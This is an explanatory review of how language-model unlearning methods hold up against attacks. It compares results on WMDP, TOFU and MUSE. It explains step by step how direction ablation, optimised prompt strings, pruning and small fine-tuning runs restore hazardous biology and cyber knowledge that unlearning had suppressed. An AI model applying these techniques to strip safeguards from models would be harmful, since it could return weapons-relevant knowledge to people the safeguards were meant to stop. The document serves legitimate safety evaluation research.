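# How language model unlearning methods compare when tested against many attacks

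## What is compared when unlearning methods face many attacks?

Machine unlearning means trying to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge without retraining it from the beginning. A large language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, and what it learns is spread over billions of numerical weights. Its developers may later want to remove what it learned from some of that text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) give the usual reasons in *Negative Preference Optimization*. The law in Europe and California lets people demand that a company delete their data. A model may reproduce passages from copyrighted novels. And a model that helps biologists troubleshoot an experiment could also help someone build a biological weapon.

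Researchers call the data whose knowledge should be removed the forget set, and the data whose knowledge should stay the retain set. In principle, the right procedure is to discard the model and train a new one on the retain set alone. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls comparison with such a retrained model the gold standard, but explains that hardly anyone can make it, because outsiders often have no access to the training data and a second training run would cost far too much. Practical methods instead start from the finished model, called the original model, and train it a little further with an objective that damages its knowledge of the forget set. This produces the unlearned model, which should no longer be able to answer questions about the forgotten subject.

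A model that fails to answer a question may have lost the knowledge, or only its usual way of retrieving it. Deeb and Roger (2024) define the difference precisely in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* For example, the training text might date the World Health Organization to 1948 in one world and 1949 in another. If unlearning has removed the fact, nobody can tell from the final weights which world the model came from. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. No one can compute that quantity for a model with billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by attacking the model and counting the answers they recover.

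An attack that recovers the answers without teaching them shows that the knowledge was still in the weights, but a failed attack doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because another may succeed. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, ran an automatic prompt search called GCG against a 34-billion-parameter model that they had unlearned, using one question from each of two subjects. The search got answers out of the original model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. Six months later, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, adapted the same kind of search to the unlearning method they were testing, on a smaller model, and recovered a substantial part of the lost score.

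In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour the model is capable of. Testers cannot try every input, because there are more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. Since 2024, several groups have therefore applied many attacks to many unlearned models and compared what unlearned knowledge returns.

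### One objective, three families of method

Most of the methods in these comparisons minimise the same kind of sum. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write it, in effect, as

forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model moves away from what it learned about the forget set. The retain loss rises as the model gets worse at everything else, and λ sets the relative weight of the two losses. Fan and colleagues sort twelve methods into three families by the forget loss they use.

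Divergence-driven methods push the model's output probabilities on the forget set away from the original's. The crudest way to do this is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training in reverse: each step lowers the probability of the correct text. GradDiff combines it with ordinary training on the retain set. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to a forget-set answer y after a prompt x. Gradient ascent minimises the average of log p(y|x), and that quantity has no floor. As Zhang and colleagues showed, an example that the model has already forgotten goes on pushing the weights as hard as before, and the model soon writes gibberish on every subject. Their remedy, negative preference optimization or NPO, uses this forget loss:

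(2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β), where r = p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)

Here p₀ is the original model's probability and β is a positive constant. Differentiating with respect to log p gives each example a weight of 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and the weight is 1, exactly as in gradient ascent. As r shrinks, the weight goes to zero and the example stops affecting training. With β at 0.1, a common choice, the probability of an answer must fall by a factor of ten billion before the weight reaches 0.18. A long answer can fall this far through modest drops per token, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A later method, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer instead.

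Representation methods work on the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network hands to the next. The best known is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), from Li and colleagues. It fixes a random direction u and a scale c, picks a middle layer, and minimises

average of ‖h − c·u‖²

where h is the layer's activation at a token of forget-set text. Every such token drifts towards the same meaningless point. The retain loss has a similar form: it is the squared distance between the new activations and the original ones on harmless text, for which Li and colleagues took Wikipedia articles.

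*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) illustrates the effect with a model that should forget that someone's father was a florist and their mother a game developer. If the activations for both parents end up at the same point, the later layers cannot distinguish the parents, so the model has to give the same answer about each one's job. Representation rerouting (RR) is a similar method that uses the angle between the new and original activations instead of the distance to a fixed point.

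Rejection methods train the model to decline. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, paired each forget-set question with one of a hundred ways of saying "I don't know" and minimised

average of −log p(refusal|x)

which is just ordinary training on a new answer. DPO (direct preference optimization) gives the model the refusal and the true answer together and rewards it for preferring the refusal. ELM trains the model towards the outputs that the original produces under an instruction to answer as a novice. On paper this family looks the likeliest to hide knowledge and leave it in place, since the "I don't know" loss never mentions the old answer at all. But nothing in the NPO or RMU loss guarantees deletion either.

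Tamper-hardened variants add a component meant to make later attacks fail. For example, NPO+SAM adds a term that flattens the loss around the final weights, and RMU+LAT trains the model against perturbed activations.

### What the attacker has to touch

Che and colleagues sort attacks by the access they require, which determines which models are vulnerable to them. When a company serves its model over the internet, attackers can change only the prompt, unless the company also lets customers fine-tune the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change any part of it.

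An attacker limited to prompts can rephrase a question, translate it, surround it with worked examples, or try a hand-written jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. The search for a prompt that works can also be automated. In the gradient-guided version, a program starts from an arbitrary string, uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would make the right answer more likely, keeps a good swap and repeats. This search requires a copy of the weights, but the finished string can be entered as an ordinary prompt. Łucki and colleagues placed their string before the question because RMU's noise persists once a hazardous topic has triggered it. A string could also succeed by dictating an answer instead of drawing out the model's knowledge, so Che and colleagues optimise a single string to work on any question.

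An attacker who runs the model on their own machine can also edit its activations. Direction ablation, or orthogonalization, grew out of earlier work on refusal, which found that a single direction in activation space largely controls whether a model declines a request. Łucki and colleagues looked for something similar in unlearned models. They fed forget-set questions to the original and the unlearned model, averaged the outputs of each layer, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction d, scaled to length one. Then, while the unlearned model runs, they replace each activation h with

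h − (h·d)d

so that the component along d disappears and the rest stays. If unlearning consists mostly of a push along d, this cancels it, and the weights never change. The attack does require the original model, or a stand-in that the attacker makes by fine-tuning the protection away.

The remaining attacks change the model's weights through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of texts. This is often done with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the others fixed. The texts can come from the forgotten subject (in-domain relearning) or from unrelated material, such as encyclopedia articles or school mathematics (out-of-domain fine-tuning). Both can work because most unlearning is itself a short round of fine-tuning, and another short round can move the weights away from where unlearning left them.

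Pruning deletes weights. Łucki and colleagues scored each unit's importance for the forget set and for general questions, then removed those that mattered only for the forget set. In an unlearned model, these include the units that suppress the forget-set knowledge, so removing them can undo the unlearning.

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision, such as 8 or 4 bits, and people routinely use it to fit models onto cheaper hardware. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) counts it among the easiest attacks because it requires neither crafted prompts nor training on the forget set. Quantization can undo unlearning because, as *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) argues, the original and unlearned weights are so close that rounding often makes them equal.

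In-domain relearning, unlike the other attacks, can teach the model new knowledge, which makes its results ambiguous. If a model answers correctly after training on papers about the forgotten subject, it may have recovered the old knowledge or learned the answer from the papers. Ablation, pruning and quantization don't teach the model anything about the subject, so an answer that returns after them was not learned during the attack.

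### The tests

Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that two tests, TOFU and WMDP, appeared in 31% of them. Attack studies rely on the same two tests and a third, MUSE, and use MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to check for side effects.

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The conference version, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge closely related to the truly dangerous kind, rather than the dangerous knowledge itself, so that they could be made public. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25% on average. Łucki and colleagues, like Li and colleagues before them, count whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability as its answer. This method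 records an answer even when the model would otherwise refuse, so refusals are not mistaken for forgetting.

A model that produces only gibberish would also score about 25% on WMDP-Bio, so every comparison needs a measure of utility, meaning how well the model still does everything else. The standard measure is MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and tasks. Like WMDP-Bio, MMLU only requires the model to pick a letter, so it doesn't test whether the model can still write fluently. Some studies therefore add tests in which the model has to write.

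To build TOFU, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. The unlearned model should forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors and remember the rest. "Forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the forgotten authors. A high value means the test did not detect a difference between the two models.

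*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text from BBC news articles published after August 2023 and from the Harry Potter novels. It has six criteria, including privacy leakage and the ability to cope with repeated deletion requests. Attack studies mainly use two of its scores, VerbMem and KnowMem. VerbMem measures how closely the model's continuation matches the real one when the model is given the opening of a passage. KnowMem measures how far the model's answers to questions about the content overlap with the correct answers.

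TOFU and MUSE first train a model on the material it will later unlearn. For TOFU, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on data about all 200 authors, which raised its answers' overlap with the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98. For MUSE, Lee and colleagues chose base models that had never seen the texts and fine-tuned them on the forget and retain sets together. Producing a retrained model for comparison therefore takes only one more round of fine-tuning, on the retain set alone. WMDP has no such comparison model because it targets knowledge learned in pretraining, from sources scattered through trillions of tokens.

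Fan and colleagues found, however, that the preliminary fine-tuning damages the model's general ability, which makes later measurements of utility harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that tests on newly taught facts may overstate how robust a method is on older knowledge. A good result on TOFU is therefore weak evidence that a method robustly removes hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

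### From scores to a comparison

Unlearning lowers a score and an attack raises it again. The recovered share measures how much of the drop the attack reverses:

recovered share = (attacked − unlearned) / (original − unlearned)

Suppose the original model scores 65% on WMDP-Bio, the unlearned model 28%, and the unlearned model under attack 52%. These invented figures are typical of models with seven or eight billion parameters. Unlearning removed 37 points and the attack regained 24, so the recovered share is 24/37, or 65%.

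Some studies instead report a plain ratio of accuracies, which in the example is 52/65, or 80%. Deeb and Roger's "Recovery Rate" is a ratio of this kind, except that they divide by the original model's score after the same fine-tuning as the unlearned one. On a four-option test, the plain ratio overstates the attack's success because it gives credit for guessing. A model that knows nothing scores 25%, which would count as 38% recovery (25/65). The unlearned model in the example would show 43% "recovery" before any attack, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.

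The recovered share can exceed 100% if an attacked model outscores the original, and it is unstable when unlearning removed little to begin with. On 1,273 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from chance variation. That equals about 4 percentage points of recovered share if unlearning lowered the score by 37 points, but 14 if it lowered the score by only 10. The share also doesn't measure utility, so a method that permanently ruined the model would appear excellent.

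Each attack on an unlearned model gives one recovered share, and the worst case is the largest of these. Deeb and Roger define their goal by the worst case, so the best unlearning method is the one that makes the attacker's best result as small as possible. The average can favor a different method. If three attacks recover 10%, 10% and 90% from one method and 50% each from another, the first method has the better average (37% against 50%) but protects much less well against anyone who can choose the attack.

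Which attacks should count toward the worst case depends on the attacker's access, since a weakness to fine-tuning matters little if outsiders can only prompt the model. Adding attacks, or allowing each one more examples, training steps, queries or tuning trials, can make the worst case worse but never better. A method tested with three hasty attacks will therefore tend to look more robust than one tested with eleven careful ones, even if both left the same knowledge in the model.

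## What did the first attack suites of 2024 recover?

The first suite tested a single model. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget the Harry Potter books. They trained it on passages in which generic content replaced the names and details specific to the series. They then had GPT-4 grade the model's continuations of Harry Potter sentences from 0 to 3 by how much knowledge of the books each revealed. They counted a grade of 3 as 1 point, a 2 as 0.2 and anything lower as 0, and called the average "Familiarity". Unlearning cut Familiarity by 77%, to 0.09.

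Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, put this model through eight tests. In four of them they tried to push Familiarity back up:

- Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian didn't help, but the original model did so badly in those languages that the test could not show much.
- Two jailbreak prompts raised the score modestly.
- Putting the opening lines of the first book, or a plot summary, before the prompt also raised it.
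- Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the series, brought the unlearned model close to the original's score. (That much text could also have taught the model something new.)

A more damaging result came from a test without an attack, in which Lynch and colleagues gave both models 1,239 trivia questions about the books instead of grading continuations. Most of the gap between the models disappeared when they had to choose between two answers, and the unlearned model did better than the original when they had to write a short answer. Lynch and colleagues suspect that Familiarity overstates how well this particular method unlearns. A continuation scores high only if it contains Harry Potter names and terms, which the training had taught the model to avoid, while picking option A or B doesn't require using those words.

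They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the model's activations. The probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original for easy questions, but there was a small gap for hard ones.

In one of the other two tests, instructing the original model to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter lowered its Familiarity, but less than unlearning did. The other test showed that unlearning had also lowered the model's Familiarity with four of five neighbouring subjects, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films.

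Lynch and colleagues tested only one unlearned model, so they couldn't compare methods. But their trivia result is a good reason to distrust a test that rewards the surface feature the unlearning method suppresses. This is less of a problem for WMDP-Bio because the model only has to pick a letter.

### Ablating one direction, then one per layer

RMU became the main target later in 2024. It pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random point. If RMU does little else, an attacker who cancels the push should get the knowledge back.

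In July 2024 two researchers attacked a public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 32 layers. They estimated a single direction in which RMU pushes the activations and removed it at every layer. The model again wrote coherent sentences about hazardous topics. Łucki and colleagues report that its WMDP-Bio accuracy under this attack was 54.2%, compared with 29.9% for the RMU model and 64.4% for the original, so the attack recovered 70% of the lost accuracy.

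Two months later, Łucki and colleagues also recovered the missing 30%, which might have seemed to be knowledge that RMU had really removed. They computed a separate direction d for each layer by taking the difference between the two models' average outputs at that layer and scaling it to length one. They then subtracted the part of each activation that lay along d.

To illustrate the subtraction, suppose an activation had two components instead of Zephyr's 4,096, and a layer's average output was (1, 2) in the original model and (7, 10) in the unlearned one. The difference is (6, 8), and dividing it by its length, 10, gives d = (0.6, 0.8). The unlearned activation (7, 10) extends 7 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 12.2 along d, and subtracting 12.2 times d leaves (−0.32, 0.24). The same operation on the original's (1, 2) leaves the same remainder. Ablation therefore removes whatever the original activation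 had along d as well as the push added by unlearning, so it doesn't restore the original activation.

For RMU, this side effect costs almost nothing. A random direction is unlikely to carry anything useful, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it will be nearly perpendicular to any particular meaningful direction. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, prove a version of this for directions drawn uniformly at random. In n dimensions, the chance that the cosine of the angle between the two exceeds ε is at most

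2 · exp(−(n − 1)ε² / 2)

In 4,096 dimensions, the probability of a cosine above 0.05 in absolute value is at most about 1%. Consistent with this, the ablated RMU model scored 57.3% on MMLU, compared with 57.1% before the attack.

NPO has no random target, and ablation did more harm to the NPO model, lowering its MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%. Some of NPO's apparent resistance to ablation may therefore come from this damage.

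Łucki and colleagues also tried ablating fewer layers. RMU had retrained only layers 5 to 7, and ablating those three was enough to recover everything. Ablating layer 7 alone brought accuracy to 56.7%. NPO and DPO, the refusal-trained model in the comparison, had changed the model throughout, and ablating any single layer that they tried gave no more than about 38%.

The attack doesn't need the original model. An attacker can instead run hazardous questions and harmless text through the unlearned model and take the difference between the average activations for each. With MMLU questions as the harmless text, this raised the RMU model's accuracy to 54.6%, a recovered share of 72%. With Wikipedia text, it raised the NPO model's accuracy to 49.4%, which was higher than Łucki and colleagues got from NPO using the original model.

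### Five attacks on three models

Direction ablation was one of five attacks in the suite, which Łucki and colleagues later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) still calls the suite the most comprehensive adversarial evaluation of unlearning methods, although other groups have since tried more attacks on more methods.

The suite compares three protected versions of Zephyr-7B. Łucki and colleagues used the public RMU model but trained the NPO version themselves, adding a retain loss because plain NPO quickly ruined the model in pilot runs. To represent ordinary safety training, they used DPO to teach the third version to refuse questions about the hazardous subjects. If unlearning removes knowledge and safety training only hides it, the first two models should resist attacks that succeed against the third.

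They count unlearning as a failure if any attack recovers substantial accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training on data that contains almost no information about the forgotten subject. Their attacker has full access to the weights and, for direction ablation and enhanced GCG, to the original model. This is a harder test than Li and colleagues intended for RMU, which they designed for attackers without access to the weights. They had already found that fine-tuning on the whole forget set undoes RMU.

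The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracies, in percent, from Łucki and colleagues. The recovered shares in brackets are computed from those accuracies. The original model scores 64.4% on WMDP-Bio and 58.1% on MMLU.

| | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 (6%) | 38.6 (26%) | 48.2 (56%) |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 (94%) | 47.4 (51%) | 57.3 (81%) |
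| Direction ablation | 64.7 (101%) | 45.1 (45%) | 50.7 (62%) |
| Enhanced GCG | 53.9 (70%) | 46.0 (47%) | 49.0 (58%) |
| Pruning | 54.0 (70%) | 40.4 (31%) | 50.4 (62%) |
| MMLU, no attack | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

A language model converts the activation at its last layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the output of an earlier layer, to read the model's answer before it has finished computing. Łucki and colleagues used it to see which of the letters A to D scored highest at each layer. The right answers become readable at layer 19 in the original Zephyr, but accuracy stays close to chance at every layer in the RMU model.

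Direction ablation recovered everything from the RMU model's weights, even though RMU did best of the three methods on the probing test by a wide margin. A failed probe shows only that the answer is missing from the activations during a normal run. RMU corrupts those activations early on, so the later layers never get the input they need to produce the answer.

Enhanced GCG, the suite's prompt attack, is an automated search for a string that goes before the question. Łucki and colleagues optimised one string of at least 100 tokens to make the unlearned model's activations resemble the original's, using six questions that only the original model answered correctly. The search requires both models, but the finished string worked across the whole test.

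A higher test score did not always mean a more usable model. Łucki and colleagues compared 24 such strings on the RMU model. Some restored fluent answers, many of them wrong, while others raised accuracy but left the model's generated text garbled. The recovered share is therefore a better measure of what remains in the weights than of what an attacker could get the model to explain.

They built another attack for RMU alone. Inserting stray characters at regular intervals in the questions made little difference. But they also used the ablation direction to find the words that triggered RMU's noise, and altered only those words. On these altered questions, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model.

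The pruning attack deleted 0.9% of the weights for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO. Accuracy rose by at least ten points in every case.

The format of a question could matter as much as an attack. Łucki and colleagues first trained a DPO model only on questions in chat format, which puts markers around each turn of the conversation. The model scored 28.7% on questions in that format and 46.8% on the same questions in plain text. Training on a mix of both formats closed this gap. Some of the strings from the prompt search also worked in only one format, with differences of up to 20 points.

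### From five examples to a thousand

For the fine-tuning row in the table, Łucki and colleagues trained on only five forget-set examples. They went through the examples three times and updated the weights after each one, for 15 updates in total. Five research abstracts (or, for NPO and DPO, five multiple-choice questions) can hardly cover the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio, so the model must have had most of the answers before the fine-tuning.

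They repeated the attack with 10, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, and with texts from the retain set and from Wikipedia. Ten retain-set examples brought the RMU model to 61.6%, the DPO model to 57.0% and the NPO model to 52.7%. The models had recovered 92%, 80% and 66% of what they had lost, respectively, while their MMLU scores fell by less than two points. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered everything they had lost. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) similarly reports that further training on harmless data reversed the unlearning done by RMU and an older method called LLMU.

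NPO's measured robustness depended heavily on the attack budget. Five forget-set examples recovered 51% of the score lost to unlearning, ten retain-set examples recovered 66%, and 1,000 recovered all of it. In a suite that stopped at five examples, NPO would have appeared to keep about half of its effect in the worst case.

The retain-set examples that Łucki and colleagues call "unrelated" are still somewhat related to what the models were meant to forget. The biology retain set consists of general biology papers, with the hazardous topics filtered out. It shouldn't contain the answers, but it's much closer to the forgotten subject than an encyclopedia article about a football club. For NPO and DPO, the examples were also multiple-choice questions in the same style as the test, so fine-tuning gave those two models practice at answering the kind of question they had learned to get wrong or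 refuse.

### Two conclusions from the 2024 suite

Łucki and colleagues' main conclusion is that current unlearning methods are not fundamentally different from safety training, because both mostly hide knowledge. In the table, four of the five attacks, all except the logit lens, even recovered more from RMU than from the model that had only learned to refuse.

NPO fits this conclusion less well, because every attack in the table recovered less from it than from DPO. It still belongs in the same group because the fine-tuning curve ends in full recovery for all three methods.

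They also conclude that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning". But NPO lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 points, compared with 1 point for RMU, so we can't tell from the accuracies alone whether it resists attacks because it removed the hazardous knowledge or because it damaged the model more generally. The training data also differed. RMU was trained on the hazardous papers themselves, while NPO and DPO were trained on questions that a GPT-4 model had written about those papers, formatted like the test. This closer match may explain some of NPO's lead over RMU.

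The cybersecurity results also weaken the case for NPO. Łucki and colleagues trained separate NPO and DPO models for this subject and ran the same attacks on them. After fine-tuning on five forget-set examples, both models scored 40.0% on WMDP-Cyber. NPO had recovered 74% of the lost accuracy and DPO 71%, so NPO's advantage under that attack was gone. But unlearning had lowered the score by only about ten points, so a chance variation of one point in accuracy changes the recovered share by about ten percentage points, and differences of this size between methods mean little.

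The finding about RMU is better supported. Fine-tuning, ablation and pruning each recovered more than 90% of the performance that the RMU model had lost on the cybersecurity questions.

### The same attacks on newer methods

Researchers have continued to develop representation methods since 2024, and Dang and colleagues ran the same five attacks on two new ones. Both start from a direction w that stands for some concept, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment. Representational addition (RAd) trains the model so that its activation on forget-set text moves from h to

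h + c·w

where c is a positive constant. Representational ablation (RAb) trains the model to remove the part of h that lies along w. A retain loss like RMU's keeps other activations in place. The aim was to make a model forget a subject and change its behaviour at the same time, for example by making it more truthful. Dang and colleagues do not claim that either method erases knowledge, and say that both may only mask it.

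They used Zephyr-7B again, so this is close to a direct repeat. The next table compares the shares recovered on WMDP-Bio from four RAd models, each with a different direction, with RMU's shares from the 2024 suite. A negative share means the attack lowered accuracy.

| | RMU (2024) | RAd, random | RAd, truthfulness | RAd, sentiment | RAd, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 6% | 0% | −5% | −2% | 1% |
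| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 94% | 87% | −13% | 7% | 49% |
| Direction ablation | 101% | 97% | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Enhanced GCG | 70% | 9% | 10% | −1% | 40% |
| Pruning | 70% | 82% | 77% | 63% | 57% |

As in 2024, editing the model recovered far more of the knowledge than reading its activations did. Direction ablation again recovered nearly everything, as one would expect when the unlearning method works by adding a vector. Pruning again recovered more than half, and the logit lens again found almost nothing.

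Unlearning had lowered the RAb models' scores much less. The version that used a random direction still scored 60.5%, compared with 63.9% for the original model. For the three RAb models that used a concept, fine-tuning on five examples recovered between 77% and 100% of the lost score.

Enhanced GCG did far worse against RAd than it had against RMU. Dang and colleagues argue that manipulated activations give the search uninformative gradients, but RMU manipulates activations too, and the 2024 search recovered 70% from it. The two searches may also have differed in effort, since Łucki and colleagues repeatedly reused strings from easier prompts as starting points for harder ones. The low figures are therefore weak evidence that RAd resists prompt attacks.

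Recovery in the fine-tuning row ranges from nothing for the truthfulness model to 87% for the random one. Dang and colleagues tested up to 1,000 examples and found that a small number from the forget set or the retain set was enough for full recovery. If they had stopped at five, the truthfulness model would have looked immune to relearning.

By contrast, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text about arbitrary subjects did not restore the knowledge, at least for these newer methods. This narrows the best-known claim of the 2024 study, that ten "unrelated" examples undo unlearning. Those examples came from the biology retain set, which Dang and colleagues classify as related to the forgotten subject. In both studies, fine-tuning on such related material restored the knowledge.

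Dang and colleagues also tested whether an attack on one subject would restore knowledge of another. They had unlearned biology and cybersecurity together, but built each attack from only one of the two forget sets. Ablating directions computed from cybersecurity data recovered 95% to 101% of the lost biology score in the four RAd models. Using biology data instead recovered 81% to 94% of the lost cybersecurity score.

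Fine-tuning on one subject recovered the other less reliably. Five cybersecurity examples recovered 84% of the biology score in the random-direction model, but 14% or less in the other three RAd models. The examples were pages about software security, so they can't have taught the model any biology. The two subjects probably return together because RAd pushes the activations for both along the same vector, so an attacker who finds the vector for one has also found it for the other.

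## What happened when eight methods met eleven attacks?

The three models in the 2024 comparison of RMU, NPO and DPO were not all trained on the same texts. Che and colleagues removed this difference by applying eight methods to one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with one forget set. They then ran the same eleven attacks on every unlearned model.

For each method, the researchers used 1,600 passages of up to 512 tokens from WMDP's biology forget set. The retain set was up to 1,600 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They also saved eight checkpoints (copies of the model at evenly spaced points in training) per method, so they could attack weak and strong versions of the same unlearning. A public model from TAR's developers brought the total to 65 models.

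Among the eight methods, GradDiff reverses training on the forget set, and ELM trains the model to imitate a novice. RMU pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random point, while RR turns them at right angles to the originals. RepNoise (representation noising), designed to prevent harmful fine-tuning, makes the activations resemble random noise. RMU+LAT and TAR train against a simulated attacker, who perturbs the activations in RMU+LAT and fine-tunes the model in TAR.

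Che and colleagues called the eighth method PB&J ("PullBack & proJect") in early versions of the study and renamed it K-FADE in the July 2025 revision. They describe it as a set of projections that damage performance on the forget set as much as possible while changing the model's other outputs as little as possible. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, a 2026 paper on K-FADE, describes it as a few steps that increase the forget-set loss. An approximation of the loss's curvature, meaning how fast its slope changes in each direction, determines where each step goes.

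### Five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks

All five prompt attacks look for a single string that helps with any question:

- GCG and the older AutoPrompt are gradient-guided searches.
- BEAST builds its string without gradients, by looking for continuations that the model itself finds likely. The string goes between the question and the answer options, because a search that could see the options might copy them into the string.
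- PAIR asks a second language model to propose a string, measures the unlearned model's accuracy with it, and asks for a better one.
- The "human prompt" is a short preamble that Che and colleagues wrote by hand and refined by trial and error.

They also tried translating the questions and filling the prompt with many worked examples, but dropped both attacks because they consistently failed.

The six tampering attacks change the model's activations or weights:

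- Embedding perturbation adds a small trained change to the numbers that represent the test's opening line.
- Latent perturbation makes the same kind of change further inside the model, at layer 5.
- Wanda pruning deletes the 15% of weights that score lowest on a standard measure of importance, which combines each weight with the input it receives.
- Benign LoRA is LoRA fine-tuning on WikiText.
- Adversarial LoRA uses biology papers instead, from either WMDP's forget set or its retain set.
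- Full-parameter fine-tuning uses the same papers but changes all the weights.

Che and colleagues used 64 held-out WMDP-Bio questions to optimise the attacks that don't involve fine-tuning, so these attacks could adapt to the format of the test. The fine-tuning attacks lacked this advantage because they used only papers and encyclopedia articles.

Benign LoRA may have been a weaker attack because it trained on WikiText, which was also the retain set. The unlearned models had already been trained to keep their behaviour on that text, so more training on it could change them less.

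The suite doesn't include direction ablation or quantization. Its pruning is also less selective than the 2024 version, which specifically targeted units that mattered for the forget set.

### A score for choosing the checkpoint

Eight checkpoints of one method can differ a great deal. An early one may have forgotten little, and a late one may have lost the ability to write. Che and colleagues therefore chose one checkpoint per method using an "unlearning score":

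unlearning score = [(W − W′) − (U − U′)] / (W − 0.25)

W and W′ are the WMDP-Bio accuracies of the original and the unlearned model, and U and U′ are their utilities. The 0.25 is the accuracy of guessing. Utility is a weighted average of three tests:

U = ¼ MMLU + ¼ AGIEval + ½ MT-Bench

AGIEval is another multiple-choice test. MT-Bench grades long written answers out of 10, and Che and colleagues rescaled the scores to a maximum of 1. They gave MT-Bench half the weight because it is the only one of the three that measures fluency.

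For example, RR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 0.44, from 0.70 to 0.26, and utility by 0.01, from about 0.65 to 0.64. Its score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96. A perfect method would score 1, and the original model scores 0 by definition. A model so damaged that it guesses on every multiple-choice question and writes nothing usable would score about −0.06, so a method can't score well just by ruining the model.

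The score does not take attacks into account. Che and colleagues also tuned each method's training settings for a high score at the end of training, so each method is represented by the checkpoint that scored best before any attack, which may not be the one that resists attacks best.

### What came back

The table lists each method's selected checkpoint, in order of unlearning score. WMDP-Bio, MMLU and AGIEval scores are percentages. The recovered shares in brackets are computed from the rounded accuracies that Che and colleagues report.

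| | WMDP-Bio, no attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU | AGIEval | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 41 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| RR | 26 | 28 (5%) | 66 (91%) | 61 | 44 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 (30%) | 71 (102%) | 59 | 37 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| K-FADE (PB&J) | 31 | 32 (3%) | 64 (85%) | 63 | 40 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 (18%) | 57 (70%) | 59 | 42 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
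| RepNoise | 29 | 30 (2%) | 65 (88%) | 59 | 37 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU+LAT | 32 | 39 (18%) | 64 (84%) | 60 | 39 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 (4%) | 67 (93%) | 52 | 32 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 (2%) | 36 (19%) | 54 | 31 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The gap between the two attack columns is the main result. The best of the five prompt attacks regained only 2 of the 44 points lost under RR, while tampering regained 40. An evaluator who used only the prompt attacks would conclude that RR had removed nearly all the targeted knowledge. Prompt attacks also barely reversed the effects of K-FADE and RepNoise, but tampering reversed more than four-fifths of them.

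ELM did worst in both columns. Tampering also raised the original model from 70% to 71%, so ELM's 102% does not mean that the attack recovered more knowledge than the original model had. Prompts raised the original by 5 points, so part of ELM's 14-point gain may come from better test-taking rather than recovered knowledge. Measured against the attacked original, ELM's recovered share under prompts would fall from 30% to 27%, still the highest of the eight.

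The unlearning score before attack was a poor guide to robustness. RR and ELM had the two highest scores, but they lost the most to tampering among the six models that could still write properly. RMU, which had the fourth-highest score, lost the least. Choosing a method by this score can therefore lead to one of the least robust, though six models are too few to show that high scores generally accompany weak protection.

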